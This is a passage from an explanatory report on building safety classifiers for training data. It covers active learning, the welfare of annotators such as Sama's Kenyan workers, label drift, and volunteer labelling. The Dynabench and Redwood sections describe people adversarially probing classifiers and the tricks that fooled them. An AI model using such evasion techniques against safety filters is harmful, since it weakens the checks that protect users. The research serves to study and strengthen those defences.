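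OpenAI corrected for this by giving some of the remaining images more weight in training. In its example, a filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs from a dataset that is half cats and half dogs, which leaves a dataset that is two-thirds cats. Counting each remaining dog twice restores the balance.

Real images aren't already sorted into cats and dogs, so the team trained another classifier to predict whether an image came from the full dataset or the filtered one. An image's weight is the probability that it came from the full dataset divided by the probability that it came from the filtered one. If the first probability is 0.8, the second is 0.2, and the weight is 0.8 / 0.2, or 4.

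This second classifier has to be fairly crude. Every image that passed the filter is in both datasets, and its share of the filtered one is slightly larger, by the same factor for each image. A perfect classifier would therefore give all these images the same weight and correct nothing. A cruder one that recognizes dogs, but can't distinguish the dog images the filter removed from those it kept, gives all dog images more weight. OpenAI therefore used a very simple model on top of a small image-recognition network.

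After reweighting, both "woman" and "man" were within 1% of their original frequency. OpenAI acknowledges that word counts are only a proxy for bias. Reweighting also can't restore a kind of picture that the filter removed entirely. If the filter had removed nearly every photograph of women swimming, giving more weight to portraits of women would restore the word count, but the dataset would still have almost no photographs of women swimming.

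For the next model, OpenAI moved away from the very cautious filter setting it had defended a year earlier. The *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes relaxing the broad filters for sexual and violent images and adding narrower ones for particularly important types, such as graphic sexualization and hateful imagery. (The card calls this lowering the threshold, but in the sense used here the threshold was raised.) The change enlarged the training set and reduced the model's bias against generating women. OpenAI gives no figures for either effect, or for how many more explicit images got through.

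### Active learning for rare kinds of text

*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes how OpenAI built the text classifier behind its moderation service, which checks what people write to AI models and what the models write back. The classifier scores text for sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment, and for the three most severe subtypes of these.

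Among sampled user prompts, 0.04% involved self-harm and 0.017% were hateful threats. A random sample of 10,000 prompts would therefore contain about two hateful threats.

The team therefore had a cold-start problem, because it needed examples to train a classifier before it had a classifier to find them. It began with public research datasets and web pages that its annotators had labelled. For self-harm and graphic violence, where public data was scarce, it used the language model GPT-3 to write examples from templates that varied the narrator, the setting and the type of text.

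After that, the team worked in rounds. In each round, it drew a large random sample of user text, masked personal information and scored the text with the latest classifier. It then gave annotators a random selection of items, some that scored above a threshold and were probably harmful, and some that scored near 0.5, where the classifier was least certain and a label would improve it most.

Markov and colleagues tested this mixture against random selection alone. Both methods started from the same 6,000 labelled public examples. In each of three rounds, the classifier scored 500,000 pieces of user text and the team labelled about 2,000 of them. The table shows the share of chosen items that annotators put in each category.

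| Category | Random selection | Active learning |
|---|---|---|
| Any undesired content | 3.4% | about 40% |
| Sexual content | 1.49% | 25.53% |
| Hate | 0.17% | 3.09% |
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% |
| Hateful threats | 0.03% | 0.67% |

Active learning found 22 times as many examples of hateful threats as the other method. But each method chose about 6,000 items, so that figure comes from roughly 40 examples against two, and the true multiple could be very different. The 17-fold advantage for sexual content is based on far more examples.

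Classifiers trained on the actively chosen items also improved more in every category. Markov and colleagues tested them on about 5,500 pieces of user text and report gains of up to tenfold in rare categories. If that text was a random sample, it contained only about five examples of self-harm, so the gains in the rarest categories are uncertain too.

### Why the base rate still needs a random sample

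Forty percent of the actively chosen items were harmful, about 12 times the rate in everything people write to OpenAI's models. Estimating the overall rate from these items would therefore overstate it, and knowing how the classifier scored everything is not enough to correct the estimate.

Suppose a classifier scores 500,000 documents and flags 10,000, and labelling shows that 3,000 of those are harmful. The number of harmful documents among the 490,000 it passed is still unknown. If 0.1% of them are harmful, there are 490, and the base rate is 0.7%. If 1% are, there are 4,900, and the base rate is 1.6%. The labels on the flagged documents are the same in both cases, so no number of them can show which base rate is right. Labelling the documents the classifier is uncertain about doesn't help much either, because a harmful document of an unfamiliar kind may get a confidently low score.

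Only labels on a random sample that includes documents the filter passed can settle the question. Markov and colleagues included a random share in every round, partly to keep their data similar to what users actually wrote. That share can help estimate the base rate, but because it was also used for training, testing the classifier still requires a separate audit sample.

### Checking the labels

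Markov and colleagues found that vague instructions produced inconsistent labels, because annotators fell back on their own judgement. The team held regular sessions to go over borderline cases and added subcategories that separate, for example, hateful statements from commentary that quotes them. As with the topical pages in web data, the aim was to distinguish discussion of harm from harmful text.

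Auditors also relabelled some items. Random spot checks were of little use because nearly everything was safe. Instead, for each category, the auditors took ten items that annotators had labelled undesired, which could reveal false alarms, and ten that the classifier rated more likely than not to be undesired, which could reveal annotators' misses. This is a sensible way to find annotators who need retraining. But it has the same weakness as active learning for estimating recall, because nobody checks the harmful items that both the annotators and the classifier missed.

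Another check used the classifier to find bad labels. The team split the training data in two, trained a model on each half, and had each model score the other half. They flagged every item where the model disagreed with the label. Auditors then read a random sample of the flagged items, and if more than 30% were mislabelled, annotators relabelled all of them. This check would probably miss errors that annotators made consistently, because both halves would contain them.

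When the team added twice as many machine-written examples to the training data as it had labelled ones, without having people check them, the classifier got worse. OpenAI also had trouble with machine labels when it trained a classifier for sexualized images made by DALL·E 3. It first labelled each image by whether a text classifier had flagged the prompt, but unsafe prompts often produced safe images. It then cleaned the labels with an image classifier from Microsoft, and people checked 1,024 images to set that classifier's cut-off. After retraining on the cleaned labels, OpenAI's own classifier wrongly flagged 9.6% of the harmless images in one test set, down from 16.9%, and caught almost the same share of the sexualized ones as before.

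### Overfitted phrases

A classifier can learn false associations even from correctly labelled examples. Markov and colleagues found that the phrase "all immigrants." on its own could get a high score for hate. The phrase appeared in 21 training examples, 17 of them hateful, so the classifier had linked hate to the phrase itself rather than to the threats and insults around it. An early version also rated "black women." as hateful with high confidence.

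To find such phrases, the team took training examples and removed words one at a time for as long as the score stayed above 0.8, leaving the part that drove the prediction. The average text shrank from 722 characters to 16. About 97% of these fragments were unsafe, judging by other companies' classifiers and lists of keywords. The rest included stray punctuation and long passages that the classifier seemed to have memorized. People who tried to trick the classifier found that it also gave high hate scores to text containing "#", probably because many hateful training examples were tweets.

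To fix this, OpenAI built 69,000 synthetic examples from templates. "[subject] is selfish" counted as hateful when the subject was a group of people and as safe when it was a "black blanket". Because only the subject changed, the classifier had to learn that an insult and a group are hateful only in combination. On user text, the average score for hate rose from 0.417 to 0.551. The score is the area under the precision-recall curve, so a perfect classifier gets 1 and random guessing gets about the base rate. The same examples lowered the score for graphic violence from 0.165 to 0.093.

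Adding 60,000 labelled pieces of real user text made a much bigger difference, raising the score for hate from 0.551 to 0.843, for self-harm from 0.086 to 0.621, and for graphic violence from 0.093 to 0.443. Public data had helped the team get started, but its texts were shorter than what users wrote and reflected different definitions of harm. Such differences in definition also affect comparisons between classifiers. OpenAI's classifier beat Perspective, a comment-moderation tool from Google's sister company Jigsaw, on a test set labelled by OpenAI's rules, but Perspective did better in four of five categories on Jigsaw's own test set.

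For a pretraining corpus, this suggests labelling pages from the corpus itself as early as possible. A large volunteer project could collect enough labels, since the FineWeb-C volunteers contributed about as many as required. But the people who labelled for OpenAI had to read about abuse.

### Sama's annotators in Kenya

*OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023), a TIME magazine article about the labelling work, draws on internal documents, payslips and interviews with four employees. From November 2021, OpenAI sent tens of thousands of passages of text to Sama, an outsourcing firm based in San Francisco with an office in Nairobi. About three dozen workers, in three teams, labelled descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. Some passages described child abuse, murder, torture or suicide in graphic detail.

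OpenAI confirmed that the labels contributed to a toxic-content detector, which it built into ChatGPT, and to efforts to remove toxic data from training datasets. The Sama workers were paid for the kind of work that a volunteer labelling project would ask people to do for free.

OpenAI and Sama disputed parts of the account:

| | Employees and documents, according to TIME | Sama's or OpenAI's reply |
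|---|---|---|
| Passages per nine-hour shift | 150 to 250 | Sama: 70. OpenAI: it set no targets |
| Take-home pay per hour | $1.32 to $2 | Sama: $1.46 to $3.74 |
| Counselling | Rare and unhelpful; one worker's requests for individual sessions repeatedly refused | Sama: individual and group sessions, available at any time |
| Limits on exposure | All four interviewees described lasting mental harm | OpenAI: it had understood that exposure would be limited and that workers could opt out without penalty |

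OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour, which Sama said also had to cover infrastructure, benefits and supervisors. Each label cost between 45 cents and $1.61, depending on whose figure for the workload is right. Finding 1,000 harmful documents at random, at a base rate of 0.5%, would take 600,000 labels and cost between $270,000 and $960,000. OpenAI put the value of its contracts with Sama at about $150,000, so it could hardly have found enough examples this way.

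Active learning reduces labelling costs by selecting items that are more likely to be harmful. In the experiment by Markov and colleagues, a person who read 200 items a day would have seen about seven undesired ones under random selection and about 80 under active learning. Both methods require the same total exposure for a given training set, but active learning increases how much harmful text one person reads in a day. If a classifier needs 1,000 harmful examples with three labels each, people have to read harmful text 3,000 times under either method.

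One Sama worker told Perrigo that he had recurring visions after reading a description of sexual abuse. "That was torture," he said. Sama ended the arrangement in February 2022, eight months early. It said it did so because of a separate pilot project, in which OpenAI had asked for images that included illegal categories. OpenAI replied that it had never intended to collect the worst of these and blamed a miscommunication. Most of the annotators moved to lower-paid work and some lost their jobs. One recalled that when managers said the firm no longer wanted to expose them to such material, the workers answered that the job was how they provided for their families.

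### What the work does to people

Four interviews are too few to show how common such harm is. Most of the larger studies look at content moderators, who decide what social media companies should remove. Their work is similar, though it often involves images and video as well as text.

In *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, Spence and DeMarco (2025) surveyed 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at one international company. About a quarter reported moderate to severe psychological distress. Moderators who saw distressing content every day scored about 4.5 points higher on a 40-point distress scale than those who saw it weekly or monthly. The high response rate makes it less likely that mainly distressed moderators responded, but the survey can't show that the work caused their distress.

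*I've Seen Enough* (Gauthier, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports clinical interviews with 19 moderators in the Seattle area and a comparison group of 26 people who labelled ordinary data or did technical support. Five of the moderators scored high enough on a questionnaire for probable post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), but only one met the criteria when interviewed. Questionnaires may therefore overstate how many moderators have the disorder. The interviewers still found more symptoms of trauma among the moderators than in the comparison group, though most were mild. Three moderators had a current mood disorder, and nobody in the comparison group did.

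The study's headline figure, that moderators were eight times as likely to have a current mood disorder, is based on those three people. The researchers also didn't assess anyone before they started the job, so some of the differences may have existed already. But the comparison suggests that the problem is the content rather than labelling itself.

In a second sample, of 166 moderators mostly from India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines, nearly half scored above the cut-off for probable depression. Longer daily exposure didn't clearly predict worse symptoms in either sample. Gauthier and colleagues point out that most participants spent four hours a day or less on distressing material, which leaves little variation to study. Their result is compatible with the finding of Spence and DeMarco, who compared people exposed every day with people exposed less often.

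Counselling may not be enough to prevent the harm. In Spence and DeMarco's survey, moderators who used their company's wellbeing service had fewer symptoms of secondary trauma but were no less distressed overall. Those who worried about confidentiality were more distressed. In both studies, people who coped by avoiding the problem did worse.

Courts have begun to consider who is responsible. Spence and DeMarco mention a Spanish ruling that a moderator's mental illness was work-related, and a settlement between Meta, which owns Facebook, and moderators who accused it of failing to protect them. Kenya's Court of Appeal ruled in September 2024 that Meta could be sued over moderators its contractors had employed. According to Radio Generation's *184 former Facebook moderators take Meta labour dispute to court* (2026), a case against Meta, Sama and another contractor was before the labour court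 in Nairobi on October 19, 2026. The moderators allege forced labour, unfair dismissal and intentional harm to their mental health. The court has not yet established any of these claims.

The moderators want $1.6 billion in compensation, according to the Associated Press' *Former Meta contractor Sama to lay off more than 1,000 workers* (2026). In its defence, Sama says it paid four times the local minimum wage and offered unlimited mental health support. In April 2026 it announced 1,108 layoffs after Meta ended a contract. In November the Oversight Lab, a human rights organization, called for compensation for data workers and tighter regulation of outsourcing firms (Ngugi, *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health*, 2026). These cases are about moderation, but if the moderators win, companies that outsource the labelling of harmful training data could face similar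 claims.

### Asking volunteers to do it

Unlike Sama's annotators, volunteers can stop without losing an income, but no employer owes them counselling, sick pay or compensation. *Worker Discretion Advised* (2025) makes this point about paid crowd workers, who have less support than employed moderators and little recourse if the work harms them. Volunteers probably have even less of both. Being free to leave doesn't prevent harm either. Spence and DeMarco cite studies in which unpaid moderators on sites such as Reddit and Twitch reported burnout and harassment, and some quit.

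Projects that label hateful material have tried simple precautions. *STEMTOX* (2025), a dataset of toxic memes, limited annotators to 50 items a day and held daily wellbeing sessions. *Building Arabic NLP from the Ground Up* (2026) also recommends giving annotators a clear way to opt out and spreading difficult items across a team. There is little evidence on how well these measures work, but a daily limit at least controls how much any one person sees.

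How much a limit helps depends on which items people get. In a batch chosen by active learning, with 40% of items harmful, a volunteer who reads 50 items a day sees 20 harmful ones. In a random sample from a corpus with a base rate of 0.5%, the same volunteer sees one every four days. In an audit sample from the filtered corpus in the first section, where about 0.05% of the documents are harmful, the volunteer sees one every 40 days.

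Volunteers are therefore much better suited to random samples and audits than to building the training set. The audit of 3,000 documents described earlier needs 9,000 labels, which 60 people could provide in three days at 50 labels each per day. It would be better to get the harmful examples for the training set from paid staff with training, limits and medical support, or from datasets that people have already labelled. Otherwise the burden on annotators is likely to grow, because automation is taking over routine labelling and leaving people with more of the disturbing material, according to *Locating Risk* (2025).

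Even in a random sample, the material would harm some annotators more than others. Participants in workshops for *Queering the Audits* (2026) worried that queer annotators routinely face concentrated hatred of people like themselves. They also described annotators unfamiliar with queer culture labelling drag performances and health discussions as harmful. The people best able to correct such mistakes may be among those most hurt by the rest of the material. If they opt out, a classifier trained without their labels may remove more of their community's pages. Letting annotators choose categories separately would partly solve this, because someone could review health pages without reading hate speech.

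## Labelling in repeated rounds at Dynabench and Redwood Research

Even carefully collected safety labels reflect the text and standards of one period. Both can change, and each kind of change needs a different fix.

When the data changes, the old labels are still correct but no longer cover everything, so new items need to be labelled. A new crawl may contain new topics and slang, websites that earlier crawls missed, or more text written by AI models. *Before the Outrage* (2025), a survey of research on predicting antisocial behavior online, also lists new tactics for evading filters.

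When the definition of harm changes, some of the old labels become wrong. A community may come to regard a familiar word as a slur, or a project may rewrite its guidelines. People then have to relabel the affected old items as well as label new ones, because otherwise the classifier would learn from two conflicting rules.

A project can decide whether to relabel old documents or only add new examples by asking whether annotators today would give the old documents the same labels. Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues (2025), in *Hatevolution*, give the example of "gammon", a word for ham that became a political insult. An old recipe for gammon is still harmless, so the classifier only needs new examples of the insult. They also mention terms for Asian communities that became more offensive during the coronavirus pandemic. Annotators today might flag old posts using these terms that earlier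 annotators passed, so such posts need relabelling.

Labels stay useful longer for filtering a pretraining corpus than for moderating new posts. The corpus has pages from many years, so its filter has to recognize both the recipe and the insult.

### How much accuracy classifiers lose

According to *HALTT* (2026), which describes a historical lexicon of hateful terms, studies consistently find that hate-speech classifiers do much worse on text written long before or after their training data. Some recent measurements suggest smaller drops in performance.

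Di Bonaventura and colleagues tested 20 language models and classifiers on labelled Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022. Most got worse at detecting hateful posts over the period, as measured by the F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1. The score of mT0-large, for example, fell from 0.50 to 0.38.

But F1 also falls when hateful posts become rarer, because a classifier with the same error rates then raises more false alarms for each post it correctly flags. The scores of another model, FLAN-T5-small, suggest that this happened. It scored zero on hateful posts in every year, probably because it labelled every post harmless. The F1 score of such a model on harmless posts is 2s / (1 + s), where s is the share of posts that are harmless. FLAN-T5-small's scores on harmless posts, 0.671 in 2017 and 0.828 in 2022, therefore imply that the share of hateful posts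 fell from about 50% to 29%.

With those shares, the recall and false-positive rate of the other models can be worked out from their published F1 scores:

| Model | F1 on hateful posts, 2017 and 2022 | Estimated recall | Estimated false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| mT0-large | 0.50, 0.38 | 49%, 49% | 44%, 44% |
| GPT-4o | 0.76, 0.60 | 81%, 81% | 31%, 36% |
| Perspective | 0.49, 0.44 | 35%, 34% | 8%, 8% |

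By this estimate, all three caught about the same share of hateful posts in 2022 as in 2017, and only GPT-4o raised noticeably more false alarms. The test also provides little evidence about how labels age, because the models' training data extended to 2021 or later where the date is known.

A second experiment by Di Bonaventura and colleagues is better evidence that new words cause errors. They replaced one word in each of 341 sentences with a recently coined word that means the same thing, so the labels should have stayed the same. Six of the 20 models changed their label for more than 10% of the sentences. GPT-4o did so for 9% and Perspective for 3%.

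In *DriftGuard*, Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on older comments from the public Civil Comments dataset and tested it on comments from 2017. They set the threshold to catch at least 85% of toxic comments in the older data, and the classifier caught 84.5% in the newer data. Missed toxic comments rose by 1.2 percentage points as a share of all comments. A monitor that compared letter patterns in the old and new text did not raise an alarm.

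Xin and colleagues conclude that general monitors can miss changes that matter for safety. But their monitor may have been too insensitive, since it also raised no alert when they switched to an entirely different dataset, on which recall was only 71%. Even a sensitive monitor of this kind could show only that the text had changed. People would still have to label some new comments to find out whether the classifier was missing more harmful ones.

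### Four rounds of fooling a hate-speech model

That second dataset came from an experiment on Dynabench, a web platform where people try to write text that a model gets wrong. In *Learning from the Worst*, Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) started with a hate-speech classifier trained on 11 public datasets, with 468,928 entries in total. They hired 20 annotators to write hateful entries the classifier would miss and harmless ones it would flag. After each round, the team retrained the classifier on the old and new entries, and the annotators tried to fool the new version. The method resembles active learning, except that people wrote the hard examples instead of labelling ones a classifier had selected.

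| Round | What annotators wrote | Entries | Share that fooled the current model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anything they thought would fool it | 11,157 | 54.7% |
| 2 | Entries based on known weaknesses of such models | 9,996 | 34.3% |
| 3 | Entries inspired by real hateful posts | 9,950 | 27.8% |
| 4 | The same, with each annotator assigned a target group | 10,152 | 27.7% |

From the second round on, half of the entries were copies of others, edited just enough to reverse the correct label. For example, an annotator might replace the name of an ethnic group with "the local council". These pairs taught the classifier which part of a sentence made it hateful.

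The falling error rate is hard to interpret because the annotators were getting better at the task while the model improved. A fixed test set gives a fairer comparison. On entries held out from the fourth round, the original model had an F1 score of 0.61, averaged over hateful and harmless entries. Retraining on the first round left the score at 0.61, adding the second raised it to 0.75, and adding the third raised it to 0.76.

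The team also tested the models on HateCheck, a separate set of 3,728 short texts designed to reveal particular weaknesses. Accuracy rose from 60% for the original model to 95% for the last one tested, compared with 77% for Perspective. HateCheck was not a fully independent test, because some of the weaknesses it covers were also on the list that annotators worked from in the second round.

In the second round, annotators reused sentence templates, changing only the group they named, so the team banned templates. The team also found that the classifier did much worse on entries by annotators whose work was not in the training data, which suggests that it had partly learned individual writing styles. From then on, about half of each test set came from such annotators.

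Agreement, adjusted for chance, fell from 0.82 in the second round to 0.52 in the fourth, as the entries became more like real posts. The team also updated its guidelines after every round, so the final training data combined labels made under different instructions. This is the second kind of drift, and it happened within four months. Relabelling a sample of first-round entries under the final guidelines would have shown how much the drift affected the labels.

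None of these tests used a random sample of real posts, and 54% of the entries were hateful. Di Bonaventura and colleagues later tested four successive versions of the classifier on their Reddit posts. The first had the best average F1 score, 0.60, and the later three scored between 0.55 and 0.59. Training on more hard examples had made the classifier much harder to fool but no better on real posts.

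### Redwood Research's injury classifier

Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, used repeated rounds of labelling to try to build a filter that almost never fails. In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) chose a deliberately simple task. A language model read three sentences of fan fiction and wrote a fourth, and a classifier had to reject any continuation in which a character was injured. The team used injuries to stand in for the catastrophic mistakes a more powerful AI system might make.

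Contractors first labelled about 166,000 story excerpts for training. Because injuries are uncommon in ordinary fiction, the team used simple rules to find excerpts likely to contain one, such as those with the word "sliced" near a weapon but not near food. Even so, only 10% of the excerpts contained an injury. Contractors could answer "unsure", which counted as an injury in training to make the classifier more cautious.

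The team then added nearly 19,000 hard examples over three rounds. Contractors wrote the first 1,492 by hand, a language model paraphrased these to make 12,514 more, and contractors produced another 4,904 with software that helped them edit existing excerpts. The classifier became harder to fool. Contractors took an average of 26 minutes to find a new failure with the software, up from 13 minutes for the original classifier, and 44 minutes without the software, up from 20.

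For an ordinary test set, the team collected 100,033 excerpts without selecting for injuries. Two people labelled each excerpt and a third settled disagreements, for a total of over 200,000 labels. Of the excerpts, 2,447 (2.4%) contained an injury. The original classifier missed two of these, and the versions trained on hard examples missed two or three. With so few misses, the team could not have detected even a halving of the true miss rate.

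The low miss rate came largely from a very cautious threshold. The team rejected any continuation that scored above about 0.2%, which also rejected about a quarter of the harmless ones. That was acceptable for stories because the language model could generate another one. A pretraining filter with the same threshold would discard about a quarter of the safe documents in the corpus.

Four months later, the paper's first author, Daniel Ziegler, writing as dmz (2022) in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, called the tone of the team's original blog post "too positive" and regretted giving a misleading impression of how much the project had accomplished. The extra training had not lowered the failure rate on random excerpts or eliminated blatant failures. After publication, a colleague using the editing software had found, in about 40 minutes, an excerpt in which a character's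 eyes explode and he dies, to which the classifier gave a 0.1% chance of containing an injury.

Search time did double, but dmz suspects that much of the improvement came from the classifier learning to recognize the contractors' style of hard example. Contractors had found simple tricks and repeated them, and the team had updated the classifier only once while collecting examples with the final version of the software. More frequent updates would have made the old tricks useless and forced contractors to find new ones. Contractors also had instructions to push the score as low as possible while keeping an injury in the text, which encouraged borderline cases and left the classifier few blatant failures to learn from.

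### Why hard examples need a random sample beside them

In the Dynabench and Redwood projects, results improved on hard examples but not on ordinary text. Hard examples are a targeted sample, so they can't show how common harm is. An injury appeared in 84% of the hard examples in Redwood's last test set, compared with 2.4% of the random excerpts. Contractors could submit only excerpts that the classifier under attack had passed, so it missed every injury in the examples written against it.

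Training on such a mixture also inflates a classifier's scores, which is why the first section set the threshold on a random sample. Suppose 54% of the training examples are harmful, as in the Dynabench data, but only 0.5% of the corpus is. The odds of harm are then about 234 times higher in training (54 to 46) than in the corpus (0.5 to 99.5). Even if the training examples were otherwise typical, a document with a 5% chance of being harmful would score about 92%.

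Hard examples are still useful for retraining. Xin and colleagues updated their Civil Comments classifier with 800 recent comments, most of them chosen because the old version got them wrong or was likely to. Recall rose from 84.5% to 87.8%, compared with 85.0% after an update with 800 random comments, half of them toxic. The comparison may be unfair, because the published error figures imply that half of the test comments were toxic for one method and a third for the other. The researchers also needed labels for the whole pool of candidate comments to find the toxic ones the classifier had missed, so a real project would have to label far more than 800.

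### A monthly refresh rule

Suppose a project adds a new crawl to its corpus every month and uses the filter from the first section, which catches 90% of harmful documents and leaves about 0.05% harmful among those it passes. The project could check for both kinds of drift as follows:

1. **New data.** Each month, annotators label 3,000 random documents from the new crawl that the filter passed, with three labels per document, and an expert checks every document that the majority flags. If the expert confirms five or more as harmful, the project collects new training examples and retrains the classifier.
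2. **Changed standards.** Each month, three paid annotators reread 200 old training documents, half of them harmful, without seeing the old labels. If the majority reverses 15 or more verdicts, the project relabels the old documents on the subjects affected.

The table shows how quickly the first check would detect a fall in recall if the proportion of harmful documents stayed constant and the reviewers found every harmful document in the sample.

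| Filter's recall | Expected harmful documents in the sample | Chance of an alarm in one month | Chance within three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% (no change) | 1.5 | 2% | 5% |
| 80% | 3 | 18% | 46% |
| 70% | 4.5 | 47% | 85% |
| 50% | 7.5 | 87% | over 99% |

The check would soon detect a serious failure but could take many months to detect a small one. It would also raise an alarm if harmful documents became more common while recall stayed the same, so the project should look at what the filter missed before deciding how to retrain.

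In the second check, annotators with the error rates assumed earlier would mistakenly reverse about seven verdicts, and would reverse at least 15 less than 1% of the time. A change in standards that affected one old label in ten would almost certainly raise an alarm. The reversed verdicts would also show which subjects to relabel.

The threshold for an update has to suit the base rate of harmful content. Xin and colleagues trigger an update when missed toxic comments, as a share of all comments, rise by half a percentage point. That is reasonable for a test set in which half the comments are toxic, but in a corpus where only 0.5% of documents are harmful, a filter could stop working completely without triggering an update.

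At one document a minute, the monthly work comes to:

| Task | Annotator hours |
|---|---|
| Three labels on each of 3,000 new documents | 150 |
| Expert check of about 23 flagged documents | under 1 |
| Three labels on each of 200 old documents | 10 |

That is about 1,900 hours a year, or roughly one full-time job. An alarm adds to these hours. If 40% of the documents that active learning finds are harmful, as was the case at OpenAI, collecting 1,000 new harmful examples means labelling 2,500 documents three times each, which takes 125 hours. Relabelling 2,000 old documents on one subject takes 100 hours.

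## Volunteer labels in two open language models, OpenAssistant and Apertus

The monthly checks described above would take about 1,900 hours a year. Volunteers gave far more time to OpenAssistant, a project to build an open-source chat assistant. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) reports that more than 13,500 volunteers completed over 625,000 tasks, which would total more than 10,000 hours at just one minute per task.

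The volunteers wrote and labelled conversations that developers use to turn a pretrained model into an assistant, rather than filtering a pretraining corpus. Their labels, some of which were about safety, helped decide what went into the training data.

### What the volunteers wrote and labelled

Volunteers wrote both sides of each conversation. One person wrote an opening prompt, others replied as the assistant, and others continued as the user, so each prompt could grow into a tree of alternative conversations. The dataset has 161,443 messages in 35 languages, 8,576 of them machine-written. It also has 461,292 quality ratings, about eight times the number of annotations in FineWeb-C.

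The writing was probably part of what attracted volunteers. They wrote so many opening prompts that the project chose by lottery which ones to continue, and 52,159 of the 66,497 conversation trees were still single prompts waiting in that lottery. Many users said they most enjoyed replying as the assistant. In a survey of volunteers, 62% found the tasks enjoyable and 41% found them repetitive. A project that asks only for safety labels doesn't offer this writing, so it will probably attract fewer volunteers.

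Reviewers marked whether a message was spam, in the wrong language or "not appropriate", and whether it contained personal information, hate speech or sexual content. They also rated messages on five-point scales for qualities such as politeness, creativity and violence.

Some definitions could lead to disagreement. Hate speech meant prejudice against a group protected by the law of Germany, the UK, the US or the reviewer's own country, so two reviewers in different countries could follow the rule correctly and give different answers. The violence scale covered both messages that described explicit violence and messages that encouraged or downplayed it. An answer about a historical massacre could get the same rating as a threat, which is the confusion between topical and toxic text described in the first section. For a prompt, "not appropriate" meant that it lacked a clear request, which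 is unrelated to safety.

### Combining the labels

Three volunteers reviewed each message, and the project accepted it if its score reached 0.6. If the score was the share of reviewers who approved, a majority of two was enough. The software removed messages that several users had marked as spam. Volunteer moderators decided what to do with messages tagged as hate speech, sexual content or similar. This resembles the second check for flagged documents recommended in the first section.

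The safety labels were less complete than the spam checks. Under the settings that Kilcher and colleagues list, reviewers got the full set of questions for every opening prompt and assistant reply, but for only about one in ten of the user's follow-up messages. These settings changed during the project. A follow-up message may have no hate-speech tag because its reviewers never saw that question.

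The project had too few moderators to read everything, so it gave them a "Trollboard" that ranked users by the negative labels, reports and down-votes they had received. Moderators could then delete single messages or everything a user had written. Volunteers also earned points for their work and lost points when others marked it as spam. Some volunteers still pasted in text from ChatGPT. The project banned users it caught and searched for phrases such as "as a large language model", but Kilcher and colleagues acknowledge that some machine-written text probably remains.

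Volunteers also ranked competing replies from best to worst. The project merged their rankings using ranked pairs, a voting method that compares replies two at a time. It accepts the strongest preferences first and skips any that contradict those it has already accepted. Suppose two volunteers rank three replies A, B, C and a third ranks them B, A, C. All three prefer A to C and B to C, and two prefer A to B, so the merged ranking is A, B, C. If most volunteers prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no ranking can satisfy all three preferences, so the method skips the weakest.

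### Who did the work

The average volunteer completed about 46 tasks, but a few very active users contributed a large share of the dataset. Kilcher and colleagues warn that this probably gives too much weight to those users' values and interests.

It also weakens the majority vote. If one person who misunderstands a rule reviews thousands of messages, the same mistake enters thousands of votes. The Dawid-Skene method could help, because it would have enough labels to estimate that person's error rates. It would have much less data on people who reviewed only a few messages.

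Information about the volunteers comes from 270 people, about 2% of the total, who answered a survey announced on the project's chat server. Among respondents, 89% identified as male, and the median age was 26. Active contributors were more likely to see the survey, so these figures may not represent all volunteers. If they do, and reviewers were assigned at random, about 71% of three-person panels would have been all male, so most sexist messages would have had no female reviewer.

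### Comparing volunteers with a classifier

Kilcher and colleagues compared the volunteers' labels with Detoxify, an open-source toxicity classifier that scores text in six categories. Across 115,153 messages in five languages, each of three human tags (hate speech, sexual content and "not appropriate") correlated with at least one Detoxify category, and each Detoxify category correlated with at least one tag. This is weak evidence of agreement, particularly because "not appropriate" could simply mean that a prompt was unclear. The correlations also don't show how many harmful messages the classifier would catch or how many harmless ones it would flag.

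They then compared 3,422 messages that reviewers or moderators had removed with 71,359 that stayed in. The removed messages had higher average scores in every category. The table gives three of these categories, with the sum of the scores in each group. If Detoxify's scores were accurate probabilities, each sum would be the expected number of messages of that kind in the group.

| Detoxify category | Average score, removed | Average score, kept | Sum of scores, removed | Sum of scores, kept |
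|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obscene | 1.97% | 0.57% | 67 | 410 |
| Attack on an identity | 0.65% | 0.12% | 22 | 86 |
| Sexually explicit | 1.39% | 0.18% | 48 | 126 |

Kilcher and colleagues take the higher averages as evidence that moderation worked. The messages it removed were indeed more toxic on average than those it kept. But taken at face value, the summed scores imply that most of the toxic messages stayed in, because the kept group was 21 times as large. The scores probably aren't accurate enough to support that conclusion, since tiny scores on tens of thousands of harmless messages add up. Reading a few hundred of the highest-scoring messages that stayed in would have settled the question.

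The averages are low even for the removed messages, so Kilcher and colleagues conclude that a toxicity classifier alone can't decide what to exclude. They are right, but mostly because moderators also removed messages for factual errors or bad grammar, and had to remove every reply to a deleted message. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how well Detoxify finds toxic messages.

### Using 800 labels to choose a model

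Volunteers played a smaller part in Apertus, a family of open language models that the Swiss universities EPFL and ETH Zürich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released in September 2025. They helped choose a language model to label the training data, but did not label the data themselves.

The labels were for preference alignment, a stage after pretraining in which a model learns from scored answers to prompts. The developers wanted to score answers to ideologically controversial prompts by different standards, so they needed to find those prompts among hundreds of thousands. They asked a language model to rate each prompt from 0 to 3 for ideological controversy (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025, *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments*). Asking for the capital of France gets a 0 because the answer doesn't depend on ideology, while asking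 whether parents should be able to withdraw children from parts of the curriculum gets a 3.

The team tested four models with four versions of the instructions and compared the results with 800 labels from volunteers at ETH Zürich and EPFL. For the test, the team reduced the ratings to two classes, objective and controversial.

| Model | Accuracy with best instructions | Accuracy with worst instructions |
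|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 73.4% | 67.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 72.4% | 59.3% |
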